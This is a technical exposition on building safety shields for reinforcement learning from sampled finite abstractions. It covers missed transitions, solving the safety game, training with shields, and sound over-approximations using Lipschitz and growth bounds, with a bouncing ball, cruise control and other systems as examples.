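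The argument also fails for folds, which are not one-to-one, and it doesn't carry over directly to random outcomes. If the bounce factor is treated as a third coordinate, the step maps three numbers (height, velocity and bounce factor) to two, so it can't be both continuous and one-to-one. A border of starting states combined with one fixed bounce factor then describes only the outcomes for that bounce factor.

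### When some states bounce and others don't

The border argument depends on continuity, which a jump breaks. One example is the ball on a grid with granularity 1, in the cell with heights from 0 to 1 m and velocities from −5 to −4 m/s. The action is *nohit*, and every bounce is the weakest possible, with a factor of 0.85. A ball falling at 5 m/s hits the ground within the control period if it starts below about 0.55 m. At 4 m/s the limit is about 0.45 m. A line joining these two limits therefore divides the cell. At the next decision, a ball that started above the line is still falling, at 5 to 6 m/s, while one that started below it has bounced and is rising at 2.4 to 5.1 m/s.

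Two neighbouring states on opposite sides of the line end up with velocities about 9 to 11 m/s apart, so the image has two separate pieces. States just below the line, deep inside the cell, form one edge of the rising piece because they hit the ground last and gravity has had the least time to slow them after the bounce. The image's outline therefore comes partly from states inside the cell as well as from those on its border.

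The cell has six successors, two for falling balls and four for rising ones. Sampling the corners finds four of the six, and the 3 × 3 lattice finds five. The ball reaches the sixth, which covers velocities from 5 to 6 m/s, only if it starts at almost 5 m/s from just below the dividing line. Only about 0.14% of the cell meets these conditions, so a random search needs about 3,400 points for a 99% chance of finding this successor, and a lattice needs at least 12 points per dimension. Missing it is probably harmless in this case, because it belongs to the fastest of the weak bounces and slow ones are more dangerous to the player, but a sampling program has no way to determine that.

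The sliver in this cell touches the border, so a dense enough row of border points would reveal it. But if a small round bumper stands in the middle of a large cell and deflects only the balls that touch it within the control period, the balls that start on the border may all miss it. Their end points then trace a regular outline, even though the cell's image has a hole in it and a separate piece elsewhere.

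### Attempts to choose the points more cleverly

Among abstraction methods, the closest to sampling where jumps occur is one for piecewise affine systems, which follow a different affine rule in each of several regions. *Data-Driven Approximate Abstraction for Black-Box Piecewise Affine Systems* (Chen and Kong, 2018) assumes that the number of regions, their borders and their rules are unknown. Its algorithm fits affine rules to simulated steps, groups the steps by the rule they fit, and then estimates the borders between the groups with a standard classifier. It also reassigns or discards data points that fit several rules or none, and merges rules that are almost the same.

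Chen and Kong build the finite abstraction from the fitted model. If the result is unsatisfactory even after refinement, the algorithm collects new data from the simulator. This active sampling adds simulations in response to what the current model leaves unresolved, whereas a lattice samples every cell the same way. They demonstrate it on a soft robot. The method assumes that the system itself is piecewise affine. The ball's free flight satisfies this assumption, but its bounce does not, because the speed at impact contains a square root.

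Falsification, the search for a run that breaks a safety requirement, has also produced something close to a sampled abstraction. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a 2014 method by Zutshi and colleagues that simulates short trajectory segments from random states and sorts their end points into grid cells. The connections between cells form a graph, which the method searches for a path from the initial states to a failure. It looks for only one such path, while a shield must account for all of them. A missing connection can make the method overlook a failure, but nobody would use the graph to decide which actions are safe.

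Researchers have optimised other parts of an abstraction. In *S^3*, Peper, Gast and colleagues (2026) list methods that learn how to divide the state space, choose the proportions of the cells to reduce the average number of arrows, or fit the parameters of the finite model. Their own method moves the grid lines by gradient descent and computes the arrows from the equations of motion with a margin for error, so it doesn't have to choose sample points.

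### A test with 100 million states

In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues measured how often their lattice misses an arrow in the ball example. They computed the arrows for several granularities and several values of n, over heights from 0 to 15 m and velocities from −15 to 15 m/s. They drew 10⁸ states uniformly at random, simulated one step from each under a random action, and counted how often the arrow from the first cell to the second was among those computed. With three points per dimension, the share was above 99% for every granularity up to 1. Finer cells raised it further, but adding sample points had a larger effect.

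The geometry of free flight may explain this. A cell's image leans by a tenth of a cell width whatever the cell size, so a finer grid produces the same kind of sliver at a smaller scale. Using more points per cell reduces the gaps relative to the cell. Finer cells do help with bounces, because the dividing line then crosses a smaller share of the cells.

The hit rate is one minus the missed mass, averaged over all cells and both actions, so it can be high even if the record misses most of a rare kind of transition. Only about 2.7% of the tested states lead to a bounce within 0.1 s. A record with every free flight right and every bounce wrong would therefore still score about 97%, and one that scored 99% could be missing more than a third of the bounces.

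The test probably tells us little about randomness either. About 18% of its steps were hits on a rising ball, and the possible outcomes of such a hit can spread over dozens of cells on a fine grid. Simulating three points per dimension could not have captured nearly all of these outcomes, so a score above 99% suggests that the simulations used fixed values, such as the weakest hit, in both the record and the test. If so, the score measures the gaps between starting points but not the gaps between random outcomes.

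Even a small share of missing steps can also add up over a long run. A game of 120 s has 1,200 decisions, so if 1% of steps were missing from the record, a typical run would contain about twelve of them. Most might do no damage, because if an unrecorded step ends in a safe cell, the shield looks up that cell and continues as usual. The dangerous steps are those that lead from a safe cell, under an allowed action, to an unsafe one, and the hit rate doesn't count them separately. The hit rate also weights all states equally, but an agent that tries to save swings may spend much of its time near the shield's limits, where an unrecorded step is most likely to matter.

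## Solving the finite game and filtering the agent's actions

Whether a missing transition does any harm depends on how the solver uses the recorded ones. The solver's only input is a list of cells, each labelled safe or unsafe, and the set of recorded successor cells for each cell and action. From this it computes the cells from which the controller can avoid unsafe cells forever, and the actions that allow it to do so.

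### Removing cells until nothing changes

Let K be the set of cells labelled safe, and let Post(C, a) be the set of successor cells of C under action a. Brorholt and colleagues define the safe cells as the largest set S for which

S = K ∩ {C : there is an action a with Post(C, a) ⊆ S}.

A cell belongs to S if it is labelled safe and the controller has at least one action there that leads back into S, whichever successor the opponent picks. This condition is circular, and the empty set also satisfies it, so S is defined as the largest set that does. A set that the rule leaves unchanged is called a fixed point, and S is the greatest fixed point.

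The solver finds S by elimination. It starts with S₀ = K. In each round it keeps only those cells that have an action whose successors all survived the previous round:

Sᵢ₊₁ = {C in Sᵢ : there is an action a with Post(C, a) ⊆ Sᵢ}.

After i rounds, the remaining cells are those from which the controller can guarantee i more safe decisions. The sets only shrink and the grid is finite, so eventually a round removes nothing and the solver stops. The solver never removes a cell of any set X that satisfies the equation. All of X lies in S₀, and every cell of X has an action that leads only to cells of X, so if all of X remains after one round, all of it remains after the next.

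Going over the whole grid in every round is wasteful. Könighofer and colleagues describe a backward search that takes time proportional to the size of the game graph. When the solver removes a cell, it looks up the arrows that lead into that cell and removes the actions they belong to. If this leaves another cell without any actions, the solver removes that cell too and repeats the step for it.

The elimination lets a shield block an action several steps before it would cause a violation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues control the inflow of a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds each time it opens. The tank can therefore gain 6 litres before the controller can close the valve again, and the computed shield forbids opening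 it above 93 litres. The specification contains only the tank's limits and the valve rule, so the 93-litre threshold comes from the computation.

Once S is known, the shield follows in one step. In each cell it permits the actions

{a : Post(C, a) ⊆ S}.

Every cell in S has at least one such action. A cell that was labelled safe but was removed during the elimination has none, because such an action would have kept it in S.

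This is the most permissive shield for the game. If a shield permitted any additional action in a safe cell, the opponent could respond with a successor outside S and from there force the game into an unsafe cell after finitely many moves. Alshiekh and colleagues prove a similar result, which they call minimal interference. For every action their shield blocks, some system consistent with the finite model exists in which the action risks a violation that no later action can rule out. The real system may be different, so even a shield that is as permissive as its model allows can block many harmless actions.

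The agent may pick permitted actions in any order without using up a safety margin. Under a shield that accepts a small risk, the risks of permitted actions can add up. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a specification that tolerates a 10% chance of failure within four steps, in a system where one of the two actions fails 10% of the time and the other never does. A shield that allows the risky action whenever the specification could still be met from the current state onwards will allow it at every step. An agent that takes it four times in a row has a 34% chance of failing.

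### Why the exact game would give a safe shield

If the arrows are exact and every cell in K contains only safe states, the shield is safe for the modelled system as well as for the game on the cells. The 2023 paper states this as a theorem, and a short induction over the steps of a run proves it.

The run starts in a state s₀ whose cell lies in S. If the state sᵢ after i decisions also lies in a cell of S, the shield permits at least one action there, and the agent takes a permitted action a. The exact abstraction has an arrow for every possible outcome of a, so an arrow for a leads from the cell of sᵢ to the cell of the next state sᵢ₊₁. All arrows of a permitted action end in S, so sᵢ₊₁ lies in a cell of S too. By induction, the run never leaves S, and since every state in S is safe, the run stays safe.

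This argument holds for any cell shape, equations of motion and outcome probabilities, as long as there is an arrow for every step the system can make, which sampling cannot guarantee.

### Missing arrows only make the shield more permissive

Let Post\*(C, a) be the set of successors recorded in the simulations, and let S\* be the set of safe cells that the solver computes from them. If the simulator is accurate, every recorded transition is real, so Post\*(C, a) is a subset of Post(C, a).

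In both games, the elimination starts from the same set K. Suppose that after some round, every cell that remains in the exact game also remains in the sampled one. Any cell that survives the next round of the exact game has an action whose true successors all remain. The recorded successors are among these, so they all remain in the sampled game, and the cell survives there too. By induction, S is contained in S\*. Likewise, if all true successors of an action lie in S, then all its recorded successors lie in S\*, so the sampled shield permits every action that the exact shield permits.

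Missed successors can therefore add actions to the shield but never remove any. If the sample points also miss an unsafe part of a cell and the cell is wrongly labeled safe, K becomes larger, which can likewise only add actions.

Two papers on abstract games contain more general versions of this argument. *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* (2014) gives the first player more power and the second player less, and shows that the first player can then imitate in the abstract game anything possible in the original. *Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2024) builds one abstract game that overestimates what the controller can do and another that underestimates it, so the true set of winning states lies between the winning sets of the two games. Sampling gives only the overestimate, and the underestimate requires a sound abstraction.

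The sampled game is more reliable when it finds no shield than when it finds one. If the solver removes the cell that contains the initial state, it would also have removed that cell with all the true transitions included, so this grid has no shield for that start. If the solver keeps the cell, the reason may be that sampling missed some transitions.

### A game with four cells

A vehicle on a slope shows how far the effects of a single gap can spread. Its speed falls into one of four bands, from A (slowest) to D (fastest), and only D is unsafe. In each band the controller can choose *go* or *brake*. The brakes are weak, so a vehicle in the fastest 0.2% of band C enters D even if it brakes.

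| Cell | Successors under *go* | Successors under *brake* | Permitted with all arrows | Permitted if *brake* from C to D is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | *go*, *brake* | *go*, *brake* |
| B | C | A, B | *brake* | *go*, *brake* |
| C | D | B, D | none | *brake* |

When all arrows are included, the solver starts with cells A, B and C. In C, either action may lead to D, so the first round removes C. In the second round, *go* is no longer allowed in B because it leads to C, but *brake* leads only to A and B, so B stays. Nothing else changes, so the safe cells are A and B.

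Nine random sample points in C would have a 98% chance of all missing the fastest 0.2%. In that case, the only arrow found from C under *brake* leads to B, so the solver keeps C in the first round and never removes any cell. The shield then permits *brake* in C and *go* in B.

The record for B was complete, so more sample points there would not have helped. The mistake was made in C and affected B because an elimination that should have happened didn't. In a longer chain of speed bands, the mistake could spread further, since any cell that relies on reaching C would keep an action it should lose.

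How much this matters in practice depends on where in C the vehicle arrives, because the 0.2% is a share of the cell and a run may not cover the cell evenly. If the vehicle arrived at a uniformly random speed each time, an agent that kept alternating between *go* in B and *brake* in C would have an even chance of failing within about 350 visits to C. But it would never fail if *go* always brought the vehicle to the lower half of C, and it would fail on the first visit if *go* always brought the vehicle to the top of C.

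### Why many misses do no harm

Most missing arrows have no effect on the shield. In C, for example, the recorded arrow to D already rules out *go*, so any undiscovered successors of that action make no difference. In B, the simulations might record only the arrow from B to itself under *brake* and miss the one to A, but this also changes nothing because A is safe.

A miss can change the result only if it leads from a cell in S\*, under a permitted action, to a cell outside S\*. Suppose there are no such misses. Then all true successors of the permitted actions in S\* lie in S\*, so the cells of S\* also survive the elimination with the exact arrows. This means S\* is contained in S. Since S is always contained in S\*, the two sets are equal, and the two shields permit the same actions in these cells, even if the record has many gaps elsewhere.

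Such a miss can occur only near the border of the safe cells. In the shields Brorholt and colleagues computed for the ball and the random walk, most cells permit both actions or neither, and only a small area forces the agent to hit the ball or walk fast. A successor that the samples miss is often next to one they reach, as with the slivers of free flight. In that case, such a miss can occur only if the border of the safe cells runs between the two.

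Even a missing arrow that changes the shield may be harmless in the real system, because the exact game is too cautious. For the vehicle that always enters C in its lower half, the exact shield blocks *go* in B because of a few states that no run from A or B ever visits. The sampled shield permits *go* by mistake, but the action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues give two reasons why their shields do well in tests. The arrows describe whole cells, so they are often robust to small errors, and enough sample points make the record accurate. Neither reason is a theorem, and nobody has worked out in general how many missing arrows the grid's caution can compensate for.

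Sometimes an unrecorded step will carry the system out of the safe cells. The cell it enters may have no permitted action, so the designer has to choose a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the least dangerous action available. A sampled shield can't easily identify the least dangerous action, since it records which cells are reachable but not how often they are reached.

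If a step that the simulations did not record ends in a safe cell, the shield needs no fallback, because it looks up only the current cell. Alshiekh and colleagues build shields that also track the history. Once the environment does something that their model excludes, the game counts as won and the shield allows every action from then on. They justify this by arguing that the controller only has to work in environments that fit the model.

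### Shields from two, three and four points per dimension

In 2023 Brorholt and colleagues synthesised shields for several systems, varying the granularity and the number of sample points. They tested each shield with an agent that picked its actions at random, over up to a million episodes for the ball.

In the table below, "no shield" means that the solver removed the cell containing the initial state, "passed" means that the test found no unsafe run, and a dash means that the paper lists no result.

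| System | Granularity | Cells | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.02 | 900,000 | unsafe run | – | passed |
| Ball | 0.01 | 3.6 million | passed | – | passed |
| Cruise control | 1 | 190,000 | no shield | – | – |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 1.5 million | passed | passed | passed |
| Voltage converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | passed | no shield | no shield |
| Voltage converter | 0.02 | 1.7 million | passed | passed | passed |
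| Voltage converter | 0.01 | 7.0 million | passed | passed | passed |
| Oil pump | 0.2 | 280,000 | no shield | – | – |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | passed | passed | passed |

The ball also passed with 8 and 16 points per dimension at both granularities. A pass puts a statistical bound on the chance of an unsafe run but doesn't prove that unsafe runs are impossible.

For the ball at 0.02, the two-point shield allowed at least one action it should have blocked, and the grid's conservative approximation did not compensate for the error. The four-point shield passed. If the lattices include the edges of the cell, as they do in Coshy, the four-point lattice contains every point of the two-point one, so its shield is at least as strict. At 0.01, where two points were enough, misplacing the border by one cell may matter less because the cells are smaller, but the test can't confirm this.

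For the voltage converter at 0.05, sampling three points per dimension gave no shield. The recorded arrows are all true ones, so the exact game has no shield on this grid either, and the two-point shield existed only because sampling had missed some arrows. Its clean test was probably luck, with the missing arrows offsetting the pessimism of the coarse grid. A user who had run only the two-point version would have had no sign of the problem.

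The same argument probably explains the dashes for cruise control and the oil pump. When two points already give no shield, more points on the same grid can only add arrows, which makes the game harder for the controller, so a finer grid is needed.

A simple check is to repeat the synthesis with more points and see whether the shield changes. The larger lattice should contain the smaller one, as five evenly spaced points per dimension contain three. Otherwise, the finite game may lose some transitions while gaining others. If the shield shrinks noticeably, the original was too permissive for its grid, though an unchanged shield could still be wrong.

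The time such a check takes varies. For the ball at 0.02, going from 2 to 16 points per dimension multiplied the number of starting points by 64 but raised the total time only from just under two minutes to eleven. For the oil pump, which has the most dimensions, going from 2 to 4 points per dimension raised the total time from 32 minutes to more than five hours.

### Training with the shield or adding it afterwards

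A pre-shield usually acts before the learning agent chooses an action and a post-shield acts after, and either can be active during training. Brorholt and colleagues instead use the terms for when the shield is introduced. Their pre-shield is active from the first training run, while their post-shield is added only after training.

Their comparison is therefore about whether the agent should learn with the shield in place. In the cruise-control problem, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing into it, and both cars can accelerate, brake or keep their speed. The agents trained for 12,000 episodes. Those without a shield received a penalty of 10 for each violation during training, which did not count towards the cost in the final evaluation. When the shield overruled such an agent after training, it often had several permitted actions to choose from, so Brorholt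 and colleagues also tried different rules for the replacement:

| Agent | Cost | Corrections by the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Shield added later, random permitted action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Shield added later, rule minimises corrections | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Shield added later, rule minimises cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Shield added later, agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Shield active during training | 6,912 | does not apply |

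Training under the shield reduced the cost by 39% compared with adding the shield after training and replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones. The best replacement rule reduced it by only 5%, even though Brorholt and colleagues spent another 4,000 episodes optimising the choice.

The vehicle on the slope shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the agent earns a large reward in C and incurs a small fuel penalty for every *go*. Without a shield, it learns to accelerate from A to B and from B to C. If the exact shield is then added, it forces the agent to brake in B. The agent falls back to A and accelerates again as though it could still reach C, so it keeps using fuel without getting the reward. An agent trained under the shield has learned that it cannot reach C from B, so it stays in A. No replacement rule can fix the first agent's behaviour, because the shield permits only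 one action in B and does not intervene in A, where the agent makes the decision that wastes fuel.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same weakness in shields that intervene only when the agent is about to act unsafely. By then, the remaining safe actions may all be poor, and an earlier correction would have reduced the agent's performance less.

Brorholt and colleagues found the same tendency in their other test systems, where they repeated each training ten times and evaluated each repetition over 1,000 runs. Unshielded agents had the lowest costs when the penalty was low, but, as in Brorholt's thesis, no penalty guaranteed their safety. For the ball, the strategy learned under the shield was visibly simpler and took less time to learn, since the agent never had to explore the unsafe part of the state space.

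When Brorholt and colleagues ran Coshy's shield for the ball and chose at random among the permitted actions, the ball kept bouncing, but the player swung more often than necessary. The agent that learned under the shield needed 34.6 swings in 120 s.

These agents all trained in a simulator, where a dead ball or a crashed car does no harm. The reason to have the shield active during training here is therefore the better final result. An agent that has to learn on the plant itself needs the shield from the start, whether or not it improves the final result.

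Shielded training has drawbacks too. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a restrictive shield can prevent the exploration an agent needs, and that experience of unsafe states may help it generalise. In one of their demonstrations, a drone delivers parcels between buildings in gusty wind. The drone learned faster and earned higher rewards with shields that tolerated a 3% or 5% collision risk over 20 steps than with no shield or a zero-risk shield. The zero-risk shield made it fly all the way around a building.

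An agent trained under a shield also still needs it after training. The agent has never experienced the effects of the blocked actions, so it hasn't learned to avoid them.

### Choosing the replacement action

A shield that corrects actions needs no further synthesis. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) notes that one can derive it from a list of permitted actions by picking one of them, and that it should keep the agent's choice if that choice is permitted. Pranger and Könighofer list some ways to pick, including a fixed action such as braking and the permitted action with the highest Q-value, which is the agent's estimate of the total future reward after that action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses by Q-value, which is easy with Q-learning because the algorithm stores a Q-value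 for every action.

In the cruise-control test, this approach raised the cost by about 1% compared with a random choice. (The paper prints this change with a minus sign, although its figures show an increase.) A likely reason is that the agent learned its estimates without a shield, so they include rewards it expects from later actions that the shield will block.

When a shield corrects an action during training, the designer must decide which action gets the reward. If the agent chose *go* and the shield made it *brake*, Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing *go* or crediting it with whatever reward followed. If *go* gets the credit, the agent may keep choosing it forever, which is harmless as long as the shield keeps replacing it. They also let the agent rank several actions and have the shield execute the first safe one, so that the agent can learn about several actions in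 one step. In a grid world of 15 by 9 squares with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best path. The shielded agents that named a single action or received punishments settled for a worse path. Könighofer and colleagues instead recommend crediting the action that the shield executed.

With a sampled shield, the rule for replacing unsafe actions can affect safety as well as cost. In the cruise-control test, the rule that minimised cost led to 29% more corrections than a random choice, presumably because it kept the car close behind the one in front, so that the agent's next choice was soon unsafe again. This wouldn't affect safety if the arrows were exact, because all permitted actions would be equally safe. But if successors are missing, the wrongly permitted actions lie near the border of the safe cells, and a rule that lowers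 cost by staying near the border gives the agent more chances to take one.

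## Sound over-approximations of the successor cells

A sampled shield can permit an unsafe action because the simulations missed a reachable cell. A sound abstraction avoids this by listing every cell that the modelled system can reach, usually along with some that it can't. Building one requires information about the states between the sample points. This can come from the equations of motion, a limit on how fast neighbouring states move apart, or an order among the states that the dynamics preserve.

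The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) contrasts sound abstractions with complete ones. A complete abstraction has a suitable controller exactly when the original system has one. Its construction requires that two runs under the same inputs converge, wherever they start. This construction doesn't work for the ball, because two balls in free flight with different velocities drift apart. A sound abstraction can be built for the ball, but a safe strategy may exist even if the abstraction's game has no safe cells.

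### Moving whole cells through the equations

Set-based reachability analysis starts from an entire cell, represented as a geometric set, instead of points inside it. The program moves this set forward by a short time step according to the equations and adds a margin for approximation errors. If part of the set reaches the ground, the program applies the bounce to that part. After one control period, every grid cell that overlaps the resulting set counts as a successor.

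In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues did this for the ball with JuliaReach, a reachability tool. They replaced the random choices with sets of possibilities, so the result of a bounce covers every bounce factor from 0.85 to 0.97 and cannot miss a rare outcome. On the grid with granularity 0.01, they compared it with sampling:

| Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, n = 4 | 19 min | shield with no unsafe run in a million episodes |
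| JuliaReach, time step 0.002 s | 24 h 30 min | initial state considered unsafe |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.001 s | 41 h 5 min | shield that is safe by construction |

The successful JuliaReach run took 41 hours, about 130 times as long as sampling. Each reachability problem takes only about 20 milliseconds, but 3.6 million cells and two actions make 7.2 million problems. The ball's motion between bounces is linear, and nonlinear motion takes longer to analyse. Even at the same time per problem, adding a third variable with 100 intervals would extend the run to almost six months.

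The coarser time step probably failed because it needed larger margins. Gravity changes the velocity by 0.0098 m/s in 0.001 s, which is almost the width of a cell on this grid, and by twice as much in 0.002 s. A margin of that size can add whole rows of false successors, and the opponent in the safety game may choose the worst one at every decision. A ball that just reaches 4 m is in the air for about 1.8 s, or 18 decisions. If it loses one cell of speed to a false successor at each decision, it loses 0.18 m/s per arc. The loss would be twice that at a granularity of 0.02, and on that grid JuliaReach could not prove that any safe strategy exists. Brorholt and colleagues also suspect that its over-approximation was the cause.

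### Enlarging each sampled successor

A program can also keep the simulations and add a margin around each end point. This requires a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how fast neighbouring states separate. If f(s) is the state one control period after s under a given action, L must satisfy

|f(s) − f(s′)| ≤ L · |s − s′|

for all states s and s′. Suppose that no state of a cell is farther than ρ from the nearest sample point. Every state then ends within Lρ of a sampled end point. If the program draws a region of radius Lρ around each end point and records all the cells these regions touch, it cannot miss a successor.

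For the ball in free flight, let the distance between two states be the larger of their differences in height and velocity (the maximum norm). If this distance is d, the heights differ by at most d + 0.1d after 0.1 s, while the difference in velocity stays the same, so L is 1.1. With a granularity of 0.02 and four points per dimension, including the edges, neighbouring points are 0.0067 apart and every state is within 0.0033 of a sampled point. The margin is 1.1 × 0.0033, or about 0.0037, which is less than a fifth of a cell's width.

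In the earlier example of a ball between 6.30 and 6.32 m, rising at 2.06 to 2.08 m/s, the 16 end points lie in exactly the four true successor cells. With the margin, they cover heights from 6.453 to 6.483 m and velocities from 1.075 to 1.103 m/s. This range touches nine cells, five of which are not true successors.

The false cells appear because some sample points lie on the edge of the cell, so their margins extend beyond the states reachable from it. Edge points help plain sampling find slivers, but with margins it is better to put the 16 points at the centres of 16 equal squares. No state is then more than 0.0025 from a sample point, the margin shrinks to 0.00275, and the program records only the four true cells.

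A growth bound is more precise still, because it limits the spread in each coordinate separately. Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, give the formula for known equations without disturbances. A box with half-widths r grows to at most

e^(Mτ) · r

after a control period τ, where the matrix M contains bounds on the partial derivatives of the equations of motion. For the ball in free flight, a half-width of 0.01 grows to 0.011 in height and stays 0.01 in velocity. A single simulation from the centre of the cell is then enough:

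| Method | Simulations | Cells recorded | False cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points including the edges, no margin | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Points including the edges, margin 0.0037 | 16 | 9 | 5 |
| Centres of 16 squares, margin 0.00275 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Centre of the cell, growth bound | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The first method happens to be right for this cell, whereas the other three can't miss a successor in free flight.

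When cells are large, the Lipschitz rule can produce an abstraction too conservative to guarantee anything. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) reports this for a car in a maze with 144 cells, when the margin around each end point had to cover the whole starting cell. Dividing each cell into four or nine parts, and covering each part from the samples inside it, gave useful guarantees. The nine-part version took about 72 minutes to build from 200 million samples. Halving the margin takes 2ᵏ times as many points in k dimensions, and Samari and colleagues describe this exponential growth as the trade-off for such guarantees.

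Random outcomes need a separate margin. Nazeri and colleagues compare two starting states under the same random outcome, so their margin covers unsampled states but not unsampled random outcomes. If the user can set the random number, the lattice can include it as another dimension. For example, when the player hits a ball rising at 2.07 m/s, the ball reverses direction and keeps between 90% and 100% of its speed. Sampling four evenly spaced values in this range, including both ends, leaves gaps that need a margin of about 0.035 m/s, almost two cells. If the simulator draws its own random numbers, the user has to combine the Lipschitz bound with statistics.

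### When one ball bounces and its neighbour does not

The Lipschitz rule fails at a bounce because no finite L is large enough. In the earlier example, two balls that fall at 5 m/s from just above and just below 0.55 m have velocities 11 m/s apart at the next decision, because only the lower one has bounced. If they started 1 mm apart, L would have to be at least 11,000, and if they started a thousandth of a millimetre apart, at least 11 million. Even with L = 11,000, the margin around each end point would be about 37 m/s, more than the whole range of velocities on the grid.

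Control theorists know this as the peaking phenomenon. Biemond, Heemels and colleagues (2015) illustrate it in *Distance function design and Lyapunov techniques for the stability of hybrid trajectories* with two bouncing balls, one following the other. Their impacts get closer in time, but between one ball's impact and the other's, their velocities still differ by as much as a bounce changes them. Biemond and colleagues therefore define a distance that is zero for two states if one can jump to the other, so a ball about to hit the ground counts as close to one that has just left it. This makes the distance continuous, but the two balls still lie in different grid cells. To use such a distance for a shield, a program would have to add margins around both the end point and the states that a jump connects to it, so it would need to know the rule of the jump.

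According to *Solutions and Reachable Sets of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2021), the ball meets the conditions for a weaker kind of continuity, in which reachable sets depend semicontinuously on the starting state. Roughly, moving the starting state slightly cannot add outcomes far from all those that were already possible. At the critical height, however, both outcomes are possible, and the result gives no number for calculating a margin.

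A more direct repair is to group the states by the number of bounces within the control period. States that don't bounce all follow the free-flight equations, so L is 1.1 for them. For states that bounce once, with a given bounce factor, L depends on the impact speed. At 5 m/s, L is just under 5, which gives a margin of less than one cell with the lattice above. At 1 m/s, L is about 20 and the margin exceeds three cells. The margin grows because a slow ball's impact speed depends more strongly on its starting height. Whether the ball keeps bouncing depends on these slow bounces, so the false successors accumulate where they are most likely to make the shield forbid an action it would otherwise permit.

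The grouping is safe only if every state is close enough to a sample point from its own group. A dividing line can cut off a piece of a cell that contains few sample points or none, and if there are none, the program misses that group. For the ball, the line between bouncing and not bouncing within 0.1 s is straight. Any piece that a straight line cuts off a rectangle includes a corner, so sampling the corners always reveals both groups. The margins must then allow for the larger distances within a group. The corner argument can't be used for a black-box simulator with obstacles of unknown shape.

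*DRYVR* (2017) describes a verification tool that uses black-box simulators only for the continuous motion in each mode. A separate graph lists the permitted switches between modes and their times. The motion within a mode has no jumps, so the distance between two runs can have a usable bound. This approach suits a car that changes lanes on a schedule better than it suits the ball, whose time of impact depends on its state.

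### Estimating the constant from data

A sound margin requires an upper bound on L, which is rarely known for a black-box simulator. L can be estimated from a pair of simulations by dividing the distance between their end points by the distance between their starting points. However, each such ratio is only a lower bound on L, because an untried pair may have a larger one. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) notes that finite data allow a lower confidence bound on L but no upper bound, unless they cover every possible input.

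Kazemi and colleagues estimate the true maximum ratio, L, by extrapolating from the observed ratios. They simulate many pairs of nearby states, record the largest ratio in each batch, and fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to these maxima. The fitted limit is their estimate of L. This is reasonable if the ratios have an upper limit. At a bounce they have none, but the fit might still return a number, which could look plausible if no sampled pair straddled the dividing line.

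The estimate can also take a great many samples. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* derives a worst-case bound for N random samples in d dimensions. According to *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019), the probability of missing the target accuracy δ is at most

3 · exp(−Nκδ²ᵈ⁻¹),

where κ depends only on the dimension. To keep this bound the same while halving δ, one needs 8 times as many samples in two dimensions and 128 times as many in four.

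Kazemi and colleagues simulate random points in each cell, fit a growth bound to the results, and add a margin that depends on L and the number of samples. If L is correct, the whole abstraction is sound with a chosen confidence. They say that inserting their estimate of L directly into the enlargement rule would give cautious results without a formal guarantee. For the ball in free flight with a granularity of 0.02, their formula requires about 4,500 simulations per cell and action for a margin of 0.0037 and 99% confidence in the whole grid. Evenly spaced points leave no large gaps, so the lattice achieves the same margin with 16 simulations and no risk of an unlucky draw. Both methods lose their guarantee if L is too small.

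A growth bound fitted to data may also hold for most states but not all. *Scen-Opt* (2026) presents a software toolbox for such fits and applies it to a vehicle model with three state variables. The starting set is a cube with a half-width of 0.8, and the fitted growth bound is about 0.87 in each dimension. The toolbox gives an upper bound of 1.03% on the risk that a state ends up outside the predicted box.

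DRYVR learns a discrepancy function, which bounds the distance between two runs over time. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) explains that the tool turns the simulation data into points in a plane and looks for a line that separates them. In dozens of experiments, 15 to 20 simulated runs typically gave a function that held for nearly 100% of all simulations. The later verification is sound if the learned function is correct. "Nearly 100%" leaves exceptions, so the function may fail for some runs, which matters especially for a shield that needs correct successors for millions of cells.

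The most dependable source for L is knowledge about the system. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that needs only a simulator that can be reset to chosen states and a Lipschitz bound supplied by the user. Badings and colleagues suggest obtaining the bound from expert knowledge or from the worst case of a model with unknown parameters. Methods that estimate the bound from observations alone need additional assumptions about smoothness. Badings and colleagues state that a sound abstraction from finitely many observations requires some knowledge of this kind, so more simulator calls cannot replace it.

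### Systems that preserve an order

The ball's motion is monotone in free flight, because a ball that starts higher and with a greater upward velocity is still higher and moving upward at a greater velocity after 0.1 s. The end points of simulations from a cell's lower left and upper right corners therefore bound the end points from every other state in the cell. In the example at 6.3 m, the box between these two end points touches exactly the four true successor cells, so two simulations are enough without a Lipschitz constant.

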